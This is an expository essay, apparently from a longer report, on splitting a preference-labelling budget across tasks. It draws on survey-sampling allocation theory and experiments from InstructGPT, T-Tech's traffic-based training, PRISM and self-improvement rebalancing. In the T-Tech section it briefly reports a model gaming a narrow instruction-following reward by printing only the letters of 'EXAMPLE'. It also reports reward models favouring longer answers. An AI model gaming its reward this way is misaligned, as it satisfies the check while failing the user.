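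If each of the assistant's tasks followed this curve and stakes were equal, the best split would give medicine about 72 prompts instead of 50, an increase too small to count as a quota. But these curves all come from mixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how fast a reward model learns one narrow subject from its first fifty examples, where the curve may be much steeper.

### The same problem in survey sampling

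Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. For example, a government estimating a country's average income must decide how many people to interview in each region. In proportional allocation, each region's share of interviews equals its share of the population, as in usage matching. In equal allocation, every region gets the same number of interviews.

Rolf and colleagues trace the theory of the best split to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. As Keto and Pahkinen (2015) summarize it, Neyman allocation makes each region's sample proportional to its population times its standard deviation, which measures how much its people differ. If all regions are equally varied, this is the same as proportional allocation.

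Variance falls as 1/n in both surveys and preference training, but the best way to divide the sample differs. A survey combines the regions into one average, so an overestimate in one can cancel an underestimate in another. The variance of that average weights each region by its share squared, p², so the best sample size is proportional to the square root of p², which is p. An assistant's errors don't cancel, because a good poem for one user doesn't make up for a wrong answer about an overdose to another. The expected loss therefore weights each region by p, and the best sample size is proportional to √p. A developer may thus want a roughly proportional test set to measure the average score and a more even training set to improve it.

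Governments also want reliable figures for each region, and proportional allocation can leave a small region with a handful of interviews. But *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* criticizes equal allocation for ignoring all differences between areas, which makes the estimates for them inaccurate. Bankier's 1988 power allocation is a compromise that makes a region's sample size proportional to its population raised to some power. A power of 1 gives proportional allocation, 0 gives equal allocation, and 0.5 gives the square-root rule, which at least one company has applied to counts of prompt templates.

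The choice of power reflects how much small regions matter. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, make this choice explicit by minimizing a weighted sum of the errors in the regional and national figures. Each region's weight is its population raised to a power between 0 and 2, and at 0 all regions count equally. A developer could do the same with tasks, and would then have to state how much rare tasks matter instead of leaving it implicit in the prompt mix.

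According to Molefe (2022), strictly optimal designs of this kind sometimes assign no interviews to the smallest areas. The estimate for each area combines its own sample with the national average, so for a tiny area the national average alone may be good enough. Similarly, an optimal design could assign no labels to a rare kind of prompt if the model can answer it well from what it learned on common ones. Molefe reports that a power allocation with a well-chosen exponent performs particularly well and still assigns interviews to every area.

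### Protecting the worst-served task

A developer may care more about the assistant's worst task than about its average. Minimizing the largest error means equalizing errors across tasks, since otherwise some prompts could be moved from a task with a lower error to the worst one. The best n is then proportional to a^(1/b), regardless of usage. If all tasks are equally hard, they get equal quotas. If medicine is twice as hard as the others and b is 0.5, it gets four times as many prompts as each of them.

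This aim can produce extreme allocations if it also accounts for stakes. If errors in writing, coding and medicine have weights of 1, 2 and 100 and b equals 1, equalizing the weighted error gives writing 97 prompts, coding 194 and medicine 9,709. The assistant would be excellent on overdoses but poor at writing, which makes up nine requests in ten. The average weighted error per request would be 0.0103, the same as under usage matching.

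Developers can also pursue the worst-case aim during training, with data they already have, by using group distributionally robust optimization. Ramesh and colleagues adapted this method to direct preference optimization. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group of examples. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high accumulated losses, then updates the model using the new weights. It also corrects for group size, so that a small group isn't underweighted because it has few examples.

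They tested the method on simulated groups and on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a small language model, Gemma-2B. It reduced the loss of the worst-off country and narrowed the gaps between countries. In the simulations, it also did better than weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. When two groups were the same size but had different preferences, inverse-size weights had no effect, while the robust method still helped the worse-off group.

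Ramesh and colleagues suggest using the method for groups of tasks, such as mathematics and chemistry, but they tested it on real data only with countries as the groups. They acknowledge that optimizing for the worst case may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances worst-case and average performance. The method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard.

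Worst-group training could go wrong on tasks where judges disagree. If people rarely agree about which of two poems is better, the loss on poetry will stay high however much the model learns. Worst-group training may then keep giving poetry more weight at the expense of tasks where more training would help. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare each task's loss with the lowest loss possible on that task, which is hard to know in advance.

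### Sampling by quota and weighting back

A developer can collect prompts by quota and still train for the real mix of traffic. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by p/q, where p is the task's share of usage and q its share of the sample. With equal quotas, a writing prompt gets a weight of 2.7, a coding prompt 0.285 and a medical prompt 0.015. On average, the weighted loss then equals the loss on traffic. To account for the stakes, s, of each task, the developer replaces p with p × s.

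The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples get most of the weight. If losses vary equally within each task, 10,000 prompts with equal quotas measure the traffic-weighted loss only as precisely as about 4,070 prompts in the proportions of traffic. The loss of precision is much larger if the developer collects a usage-matched set and then weights it to count the three tasks equally. Each of the fifty medical prompts then gets a weight of 67, and the 10,000 prompts estimate the equal-weight loss only as precisely as about 425 prompts with equal quotas. This favours collecting more of the rare prompts at the start, since weighting them down later loses less precision than weighting up a handful.

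Weights may also have less effect than their size suggests. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and counted errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, this weighting changed how often the network answered "dog". After many passes through the data, networks trained with very different error weights gave similar answers. The result also held for BERT, an earlier language model, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

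Weights matter most when a model can't fit every training example, because they then influence which ones it gets wrong. That was true of the straight line on the curve, but a large network can fit every example. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the effect. A small follow-up project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weights had an effect early in training. Like Byrd and Lipton, it also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect. How much a weight of 67 counts in practice therefore depends on training settings unrelated to medicine, such as regularization and the length of training.

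Changing the sample did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the pictures of one animal, the network predicted the other more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Similarly, a large weight on the fifty medical prompts may not make up for the missing examples.

Preference training probably stops too early for the effect of the weights to fade completely. Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, while the fading took more than a hundred. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used weights in three passes of preference training on a model that extracts and labels information from patients' messages. Giving more weight to examples with rare labels raised the average score from 72.7 to 74.7 out of 100. But the model had scored about 78 before preference training, so the weights reversed only part of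 the drop.

With two further changes, the score rose to 80.8. One label with 13 examples gained 19 points, but another with 37 lost almost 17. Those changes may have caused either result, and the task is narrow, so the study shows only that weights can have some effect in a short preference run.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula needs a weight for the harm done by each kind of error. Nobody has a list of these weights, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is much better than none. Suppose a medical error should have a weight of 100 but the developer gives it 10. With b equal to 1, the resulting split causes a third more harm than the best one. A weight of 1,000 causes the same increase. Giving all errors the same weight and splitting by the square root of usage causes 2.6 times as much harm as the best split. The formula also assumes that every judgement has the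 same price. If a medical judgement costs c times as much as the others because it takes a doctor, the developer should divide the task's p × s × a by c before applying the power.

The assumption that tasks are independent, so that only medical prompts improve medical answers, is harder to defend. Rolf and colleagues relaxed it by giving each group's error three parts. One falls with the group's own examples, one falls with the total number of examples from all groups, and one never falls. Only the first depends on the mix, so the best split is the same as when tasks are independent. For example, a reward model might learn from any prompt that clear answers are better, and need medical prompts only to learn which symptoms are urgent. If it could learn everything useful about medicine from any prompt, the mix would not affect medical answers.

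Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that groups differ widely in how much they benefit from a larger share of the training data. They fine-tuned models on a fixed number of examples and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, a model was as accurate for older patients when it had trained on none of their images as when it had trained only on theirs. On images of skin lesions, a model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether a larger share would help.

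Alloula and colleagues argue that the benefit of giving a group a larger share of the training data depends on how differently the model represents the groups before fine-tuning. If it represents two groups similarly, examples of one can stand in for examples of the other. They found a correlation between the two quantities, and proved a limited version of the claim for models in which only the last layer changes. A developer could in principle check whether a model represents medical questions much like ordinary factual ones before paying doctors to judge answers. The experiments used classifiers for images and online comments, so this check is untested for preference data. Differences in representation might help explain why InstructGPT could follow instructions in French but accepted false premises, although both were rare in its training.

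Some prompts may also teach far more than others. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved that training on the test distribution isn't always best, even with the best efficient learning method. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, but whose outputs on a few special inputs reveal that key. A learner trained on the special inputs can read the key and predict every output, while one trained on random inputs, like those in the test, almost never sees a special input. The function is artificial and the proof relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The result rules out a general theorem that matching usage is always best, but gives no reason to expect a particular quota to work better.

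Evidence from chemistry favours matching. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) compares ways of choosing training data for models that predict how atoms interact. With a fixed amount of data, models tended to do better when the chemistry of their training set resembled that of the test set. Sampling evenly across types of chemistry sometimes beat random sampling, but largely because it added types that were common in the test set. A skill quota could likewise raise a benchmark score by adding prompts for skills that are common in the benchmark.

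The last assumption is that all tasks share one learning curve. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five datasets, including images, book reviews and records of online courses. Their estimates of b ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54 and often differed between two groups in the same dataset. When b differs between tasks, the best split depends on the size of the budget, and a larger share of prompts should go to the tasks the model learns slowly as the budget grows. The estimates were also unstable. Alloula and colleagues had the same problem with their own data and fitted straight lines instead.

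A developer could estimate the curves from a small pilot before spending the rest of the budget. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews, using 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to choose a split that would reduce the larger of the two genres' errors. On average, the chosen splits did reduce it compared with equal or population shares, and they did not raise the overall error. But for a follow-up set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across ten pilots.

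An imprecise split may be good enough, because average error often changes little near the best split. In an image test, Rolf and colleagues found that overall error stayed fairly flat when one group made up between 10% and 80% of the training set and rose sharply outside that range. Within the range, the errors of individual groups could still change considerably. If preference data behaves similarly, a developer can raise a rare task's share of the data well above its share of usage with little effect on the average user.

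## Experiments that change the prompt mix

The formulas require measuring how fast a model improves at a task as the task's share of the prompts grows, and how much prompts for one task improve the answers to another. Measuring either takes an experiment that changes the mix but keeps the base model, the number of examples and the source of the scores the same. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

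### InstructGPT against public task collections

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, which are collections of public research tasks, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, with a written instruction attached to each. They trained each version on about a million examples and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on their own reward model, which if anything should have helped the FLAN and T0 models. Contractors then compared the models' answers to customers' prompts, and preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (both ±4 points).

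InstructGPT also had the advantages of preference training and a familiar source of test prompts, so the version trained only on demonstrations is a fairer comparison for FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues describe FLAN and T0 as slightly worse than this version, but the gap they report is wide. FLAN's answers beat the demonstration model's 29.8% of the time and T0's beat them 26.8% of the time, while InstructGPT's beat them 73.4% of the time. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over FLAN therefore probably existed before any preference training.

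The experiment doesn't show that usage matching produced the advantage. Contractors wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts, so the result shows that about 13,000 varied instructions with handwritten answers worked better than a million benchmark examples. Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets favour tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Public datasets are also less varied than real requests. FLAN may differ from customers' prompts in both ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Resampling FLAN's tasks to match customers' shares and training again could help answer that. The researchers expected that the broadest model would combine public datasets with varied instructions like those customers write.

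### What customers' prompts left out

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores below GPT-3's on SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions about a passage that often need counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. Customers seldom sent requests like these. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the comparison prompts, and rewriting, which included translation, made up 6.6%.

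The researchers reversed most of the drop in scores without adding any prompts for these tasks. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in updates that trained the model to predict text from its original training data. This reduced the drop on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point worked worse, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

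The extra updates trained the model partly on text that no customer had sent, and its answers to customers' prompts were hardly worse. This somewhat supports training on material outside the deployment distribution. But web text is not a set of reading comprehension prompts, and the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred passages with questions would have worked better or with fewer resources.

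The hand-picked examples of InstructGPT handling French and code are even weaker evidence. In the code example, InstructGPT explains the purpose of a list in a short program, but its answer isn't quite correct. GPT-3 answers the same question about half the time. So part of what looks like learning from common prompts was an ability GPT-3 already had, which preference training made easier to bring out.

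Rare prompts don't explain every weakness. InstructGPT did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Yet about 26% of the training prompts used for comparisons contained explicit constraints, not counting safety constraints. Requests with several constraints at once may have been much rarer, or the comparisons may not have taught the skill well. InstructGPT also hedged too much on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the labelling instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Adding more simple questions under the same instructions would probably have produced more hedging.

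### Sampling one company's traffic

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe how the technology company T-Tech replaced many of its internal language models with one built on the open model Qwen3-32B. Six months after its release, the new model handled half of the traffic on the company's platform, or 116 million requests a month from more than 200 applications.

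Most of these requests come from software that fills in the same template repeatedly. In one subset of the traffic, 55.5% of requests were for classification, about 12% involved calling software tools, 8.6% were for summaries, and 5.2% were for new content. Classification made up only 3.5% of InstructGPT's comparison prompts, which came from people typing into a web page. The companies' users differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the suspicion that OpenAI's sample left out a lot of repetitive work.

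Templates make it hard to build a useful test from traffic. A random sample of 1,000 requests might contain hundreds of copies of one classification prompt with a different customer message in each. Tsymboi and colleagues therefore group requests by template before sampling:

1. A program splits each prompt into segments and masks the parts that vary, such as numbers, identifiers and long strings of text.
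2. It groups prompts whose masked versions are nearly identical and treats each group as one template.
3. It gives each template a number of places in proportion to the square root of how often it occurs.
4. Within each template, it picks the prompts whose variable parts differ most from one another.

T-Tech's sampler weights each template by the square root of how often it occurs. If three templates occur 10,000 times, 400 times and once, a random sample would give them about 96%, 4% and 0.01% of the places, while the sampler gives them about 83%, 17% and 1%. T-Tech's developers chose this rule so that frequent templates would neither disappear nor dominate. It has the same form as the square-root rule for splitting a labelling budget, but T-Tech did not measure whether that rule's assumptions hold for its tasks.

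The researchers compared their sampler with random sampling and with a method that keeps adding the prompt least like those already chosen. They measured diversity as the average difference in wording between pairs of prompts. They measured how far a sample had moved from the traffic using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical mixes and grows as they diverge.

| Way of sampling | Diversity | Distance by model requested | Distance by prompt length | Distance by application | Distance by task type |
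|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Least similar prompt next | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

A fourth method, which tags prompts by topic and selects for a variety of tags, moved the mix of task types much further from the traffic mix, to a distance of 0.145.

Sampling by template gives slightly more diversity than the method designed for diversity and stays much closer to the traffic. It still departs a long way from the real shares of each application, at 0.281 against 0.001 for a random sample, because the square root reduces the share of the busiest templates. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Tsymboi and colleagues make, that their sampler is the only one that improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. It also means that the scores on T-Tech's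 test are not a true traffic-weighted average, though they resemble one.

The way of judging answers also had to vary by task, because a test with the right prompts can still mislead if the judge uses the wrong standard. When one language model compared pairs of answers for every kind of request, its agreement with human annotators was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.85 after the developers checked classification and extraction against reference answers and gave the judge written criteria for summaries and other writing.

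### What T-Tech trained on

To decide what to train, the developers asked three annotators to find the main fault in each of 2,500 responses. Mistakes in following instructions, including formatting, made up 37.9% of the faults, classification errors 36.0%, and gaps in knowledge 19.0%. The developers gave instruction following its own training run but left classification out because, they said, a wrong classification rarely gives a clear signal to reward when the model answers without reasoning first. Whether a weakness got its own set of prompts therefore depended on whether it could be checked automatically, as well as on how common it was.

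Training began with one supervised stage that mixed all the data. From this shared model the developers started three reinforcement-learning runs, one each for general requests, instruction following and tool use, and then merged the resulting models by blending their parameters. For the general run they combined roughly 80% general-purpose examples from a Russian instruction collection with 20% from T-Tech's traffic. They drew the traffic examples with the template sampler, whose square-root rule changed the mix of those prompts. They do not report trying other ratios.

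The next table shows scores out of 100 after each run. The in-house test is the one built from T-Tech's traffic.

| Model | In-house test | Public chat test in Russian | Instruction following in Russian | Tool use in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supervised model | 66.00 | 92.45 | 78.7 | 58.18 |
| After general training | 70.73 | 95.26 | 77.3 | 55.59 |
| After instruction-following training | 64.34 | 94.88 | 82.7 | 59.78 |
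| After tool-use training | 62.69 | 92.14 | 78.4 | 66.73 |
| Merged model | 69.57 | 93.87 | 79.9 | 65.96 |

Training on one skill improved that skill but lowered the in-house score, from 66.00 to 64.34 for instruction following and to 62.69 for tool use. General training raised the in-house score by nearly five points and lowered tool use by 2.6. This is evidence against the idea that rare skills improve by themselves when common ones do. However, the runs differed in their rewards as well as their prompts. The general run used a reward model, while the tool-use run gave a point only when the model's call matched the reference exactly. The loss on everyday requests may come from that narrow reward rather than the narrow prompts.

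A narrow reward for instruction following can badly distort a model's answers. At first the developers rewarded the model only for satisfying constraints that a program could check. In one case, the instructions required the lines of the answer to begin with the letters of "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many of 250 Americans would probably have allergies. The model printed the seven letters, one to a line, and nothing else. The developers fixed this by also penalizing answers that a reward model scored below a stronger model's typical answer to the same prompt.

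Mixing did much less harm in supervised training than in reinforcement learning, where the conflicts between skills appeared. The shared supervised model came within about a point of single-domain models in both instruction following and tool use, and it beat the general-domain model 66.00 to 62.18 on the in-house test. The effect of a mix at one training stage may therefore not hold at another.

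### Preference data from the company's own requests

Only one experiment in T-Tech's study changed the preference data. The developers trained one reward model on general preference pairs and another on a mixture of general and in-house pairs, then ran the same reinforcement learning with each. The model trained with the mixed reward model scored lower on the in-house test, 68.58 against 70.73, although the in-house pairs should have raised that score if matching the deployment distribution helped. It also scored lower on the public chat test, 93.51 against 95.26.

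The average answer on the in-house test grew from 286 to 362 tokens, about 27%. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned superficial stylistic habits from the in-house pairs. Reward models often favour longer answers, and T-Tech's developers had already had to add a length penalty. If the annotators or models that judged the in-house pairs favoured long answers, the result reflects that preference and is weak evidence about the effect of the prompts.

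The difference of 2.15 points is larger than the standard deviation of 0.77 that T-Tech found in the in-house score when it merged five different sets of checkpoints in the same way. But that figure measures variation among checkpoints, not among separate training runs, and T-Tech reports only one result for one in-house mixture. The result suggests that preference pairs from the product's own traffic don't guarantee an improvement. A larger share of in-house pairs, or cleaner ones, might still help.

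The released version of the model provides a second test because T-Tech trained it with the same recipe but left out all internal data. Its scores on public tests were close to those of the deployed version. It was slightly ahead in Russian instruction following (80.7 against 79.9) and Russian tool use (66.84 against 65.96), and slightly behind on other tests. The main difference was on the in-house test, where the released version scored 66.8 and the deployed one 69.57. Qwen3-32B scored 59.49 on that test before this training, so the recipe without internal data produced nearly three quarters of the deployed version's improvement.

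The researchers reasonably conclude that the recipe accounts for much of the gain, but the released version was also informed by T-Tech's traffic, because the developers had chosen its skills by reading faults in real responses. They wrote new prompts for those skills with the help of models. For instruction following, they started with 54 handwritten constraints and ended with 26,000 examples. On a test of constraints taken from real company requests, the released version scored 83, compared with 67 for the original model. Using the traffic to identify faults apparently helped more than training on it. The developers also thought that their in-house instructions might be too alike to teach the model to handle new constraints, which is a reason to write prompts rather than sample them.

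### Changing the shares one at a time

T-Tech's developers also varied the prompt shares within reinforcement learning, mostly on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to save computing time. In one set of runs, they took a model that had completed general training and trained it on tool use and instruction following together, in different proportions.

| Tool use / instruction following | Instruction following in Russian | Tool use in Russian | Tool use in English | In-house test |
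|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.7 | 52.45 | 60.82 | 58.31 |
| 80% / 20% | 78.0 | 53.94 | 63.71 | 59.03 |
| 65% / 35% | 80.0 | 55.16 | 63.81 | 61.57 |
| 50% / 50% | 77.9 | 55.13 | 63.41 | 60.50 |

Every ratio improved every score, and the differences between ratios were smaller than most of the gains over the starting point. Scores rose no more when instruction following made up half the prompts than when it made up a fifth. The middle ratio did best throughout, but each ratio had only one run, so a two-point gap could be luck. Rolf and colleagues found a similar flat region, where results barely changed, when they varied group shares in an image test.

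The starting point made a bigger difference. Without the earlier general training, training on the same pair of skills raised instruction following from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered English tool use from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding general prompts restored tool use but lowered instruction following to 68.7, below where it had started. On the 32-billion-parameter model, training on everything together gave a slightly higher in-house score than merging (70.27 against 69.57), but Russian tool use was five points lower and instruction following nearly three points lower. T-Tech's developers chose merging, partly because joint training would require a new search for the right ratio whenever they added a skill.

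When the developers raised the Russian share of the tool-use data from 30% to 60%, Russian scores moved by at most 1.8 points and tended to be slightly higher with less Russian. But a small group of other prompts had a large effect. The model had learned to call a tool when in doubt, because the reward gave credit for correct tool calls. The developers made examples in which no available tool fitted the request and the right response was to say so. In the final mixture, these were 10% of the examples that needed a text answer, or about 2% of all the tool-use examples.

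On the large model, adding examples in which no tool applies raised the score for recognizing such cases from 78.3 to 88.5, and overall accuracy from 71.4 to 72.7. This is about the best case for a small quota, because the added prompts corrected a specific fault and took little away from the rest. The answers also had a right form that could be checked, and telling a user that no tool fits is easier to teach by example than judging how urgent a symptom is. The developers warn that they trust the direction of these results but not the exact sizes, since they ran most settings once and used the same benchmark to choose the mixture and to report on it.

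### Equal shares of maths, code and science

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) compared balanced and unbalanced prompt sets in *PRISM*. They studied mid-training, a stage between the first training on web text and later fine-tuning, in which a model trains on more carefully chosen material. They then applied reinforcement learning with each prompt set, rewarding answers that a program could verify.

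The researchers chose prompts for the unbalanced mix by difficulty, after having Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, try each prompt 16 times. For maths, they kept 19,000 prompts that the model had solved exactly once. The model solved few code and science prompts, so they kept every one it had solved at least once, about 7,000 for code and 17,000 for science. For the balanced mix, they brought each subject up to 19,000 by adding prompts that the model had failed all 16 times. This doubled code's share of the mix, from about 16% to a third.

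Gains in maths and code were similar with either mix. On the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro, scores on the LiveCodeBench coding test rose by 5.62 points with the unbalanced mix and 4.30 with the balanced one, even though the balanced mix had far more code. In science, the better mix depended on the model. Granite-4 Micro did better with the balanced mix, while the larger Mistral-Small 24B gained 27.95 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, with the unbalanced mix and 25.93 with the balanced one.

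Besides equalizing the counts, the researchers made the balanced set a third larger, added prompts that were harder by construction, and varied the wording of the science prompts' format instructions. They credit this last change with most of the science gains under the balanced mix. Adding 12,000 code prompts that a model has just failed sixteen times is also a poor test of whether code deserves a bigger share, because a prompt gives no reward to learn from until the model solves it. The added prompts weren't useless, though, since Granite-3.3 started solving some of them during training.

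A second comparison in *PRISM* gives clearer results because it varies the mix separately at two stages. For three models, it includes or leaves out science in mid-training, and again in reinforcement learning. The table gives the GPQA-Diamond scores.

| Science in mid-training? | Science in reinforcement learning? | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Granite-3.3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 23.06 | 35.52 | 29.12 |
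| No | Yes | 24.75 | 35.69 | 28.28 |
| Yes | No | 34.01 | 52.86 | 40.91 |
| Yes | Yes | 36.03 | 51.52 | 41.75 |

Adding science to reinforcement learning changed the scores by about two points at most, and lowered them in two of the six comparisons. Adding it to mid-training raised them by 11 to 17 points. Granite-3.3 reached its highest science score with no science prompts in reinforcement learning. Runwal and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning amplifies what the model has already learned, and that the mix matters most earlier in training.

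For a developer choosing preference prompts, this is the best evidence that a skill with a tiny share can still improve. Meta's experience with long documents in Llama 3 pointed the same way. But the skill has to be in the model already, and the maths and code training probably also taught the model to reason towards correct answers to the science questions. Maths training is less likely to teach a model how to talk to someone in distress. The scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, which inflates them all and makes small differences between runs less reliable.

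### Easy questions crowding out hard ones

A balanced set of prompts can become lopsided before the model trains on it. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studies this in models that answer questions about images. In self-improvement, a model answers each question several times and then trains on its correct answers, and this repeats for several rounds. An easy question may yield eight correct answers and a hard one only one, so the easy question gets eight times the weight.

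The original questions were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. The easiest level made up 51.1% of the model's correct answers, and the hardest made up 1.5%. The imbalance grew with each round, and answers to hard questions became shorter. "Head" and "tail" here mean easy and hard questions, not common and rare requests, though a developer who keeps only answers that pass a check may see the share of rare requests shrink in the same way.

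The researchers tried four remedies. Clipping keeps at most four correct answers per question, much as OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per customer. Padding repeats the correct answers to hard questions until every question has the same number of them. Extra attempts let the model try again on questions it often gets wrong, and guided attempts let it continue from part of a correct solution. They tested two models, each with 8 and with 16 answers per question. The table shows the final score averaged over three tests.

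| Model and answers per question | No remedy | Clipping | Padding | Extra attempts | Guided attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | 40.98 | 41.78 | 42.78 | 42.47 | 42.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | 41.36 | 42.43 | 42.28 | 41.96 | 43.94 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | 48.32 | 49.36 | 49.99 | 49.11 | 50.84 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 16 | 49.60 | 47.94 | 51.86 | 49.08 | 50.03 |

Fourteen of the sixteen runs with a remedy did better than the untreated run, and the average gain across all sixteen was about 1.1 points. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 3.86 points, matches the average gain of the best remedy in each of the four settings on the one test drawn from the same data as the training questions. Gains were smaller on the two tests drawn from other data, and scores fell in some runs.

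The method of rebalancing also affected the results. With Qwen2-VL and 16 answers, a cap of four correct answers per question worked better than a cap of two or eight. Removing the questions that the model always got right lowered the average slightly, from 41.36 to 41.27, and lowered the score more on the test closest to the training data, so the model still needed some easy questions. Padding added only copies, and Guo and colleagues note that too much repetition reduces variety and can lead a model to memorize. Guided attempts, which produce new answers to hard questions, beat padding in two of the four settings and lost in the other two. These results don't settle whether a developer who wants to give rare medical questions more weight should repeat the few they have or pay for new ones.

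### The comparison still missing

In all these studies, moderate changes to a skill's share had small effects, while leaving out a whole kind of example sometimes had large ones. The results also depended on what the model had learned before that stage of training. But almost all the experiments that tried a range of shares used training with checkable answers, where a correct response earns the same reward whoever reads it. Human preferences are noisier and cost more, and reward models tend to learn slowly from them.

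None of the studies trains two reward models on the same number of human judgements, one using prompts that match usage and the other using prompts set by quota, and tests both on the same requests. T-Tech's reward-model experiment comes closest, but it changed the source of the pairs without reporting how the result varied with the share from each source. The studies also report averages. T-Tech's in-house score covers more than 200 applications, so a gain of a few points could hide a loss for one of them.

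A proper comparison would need a large test of rare requests. Suppose the invented assistant gives dangerous answers to 10% of urgent medical questions after usage-matched training, and to 5% after training with a quota. The developer would need about 430 of these questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A random sample of the assistant's traffic would need about 87,000 prompts to include that many.

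## What usage logs contain and leave out

A developer who wants to match usage first has to measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on the requests their assistants receive, which can be used to work out what a usage-matched prompt set would contain today and how long it would stay accurate.

### ChatGPT's mix and Claude's

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about a million ChatGPT messages into 24 categories and grouped those into seven topics. A language model did the sorting, so no researcher read the messages. For each one it also saw the ten messages before it, because a message like "10 more" could be a request for anything. Four topics cover most of the traffic:

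- Practical guidance is advice fitted to the user, such as tutoring, how-to instructions or a personal workout plan.
- Seeking information means asking for facts that are the same for everyone, such as a marathon's qualifying times.
- Writing includes editing, translating and summarizing the user's own text as well as producing new text.
- Technical help is programming, mathematics and data analysis.

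The newest global shares come from an OpenAI breakdown cited in another paper with the main title *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). It lists 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information, 21.5% writing and 8.5% technical help, which leaves 19.2% for images, self-expression and everything else.

The figures probably come from *Signals individual data* (2026), a series on OpenAI's website that covers messages sent on individual plans between July 2024 and September 2026. The series leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) also quotes 28.8% for practical guidance from this series, but puts writing at 28.1%. Writing's share has been falling, so the two papers may have used different months.

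Claude, Anthropic's assistant, receives a different mix of requests from ChatGPT. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. A developer choosing 10,000 prompts would include 850 for technical help if they copied ChatGPT's mix, and roughly 1,700 for technical work if they copied Claude's. The real gap may be larger because Anthropic counts outputs, so a conversation in which Claude explains a bug would count as an explanation, while OpenAI would count it as technical help.

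Work also makes up a larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, a news report on the March edition of the index, 45% of conversations on Claude's website were for work, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework. Even with coursework counted as non-work, the non-work share is 54%, compared with the 73% of ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classed as unrelated to work in June 2025.

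One company can also have several mixes of requests at once. The trade news site PPC Land reports that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude's website and rose by 14% in its API, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests. To match usage for a single model that serves both, Anthropic would have to decide how much weight to give each channel.

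### How far an old sample would be off

The next table gives the ChatGPT shares that Chatterji and colleagues report for two dates a year apart, followed by the newest figures. The newest breakdown has no separate figures for the last two rows.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21.5% |
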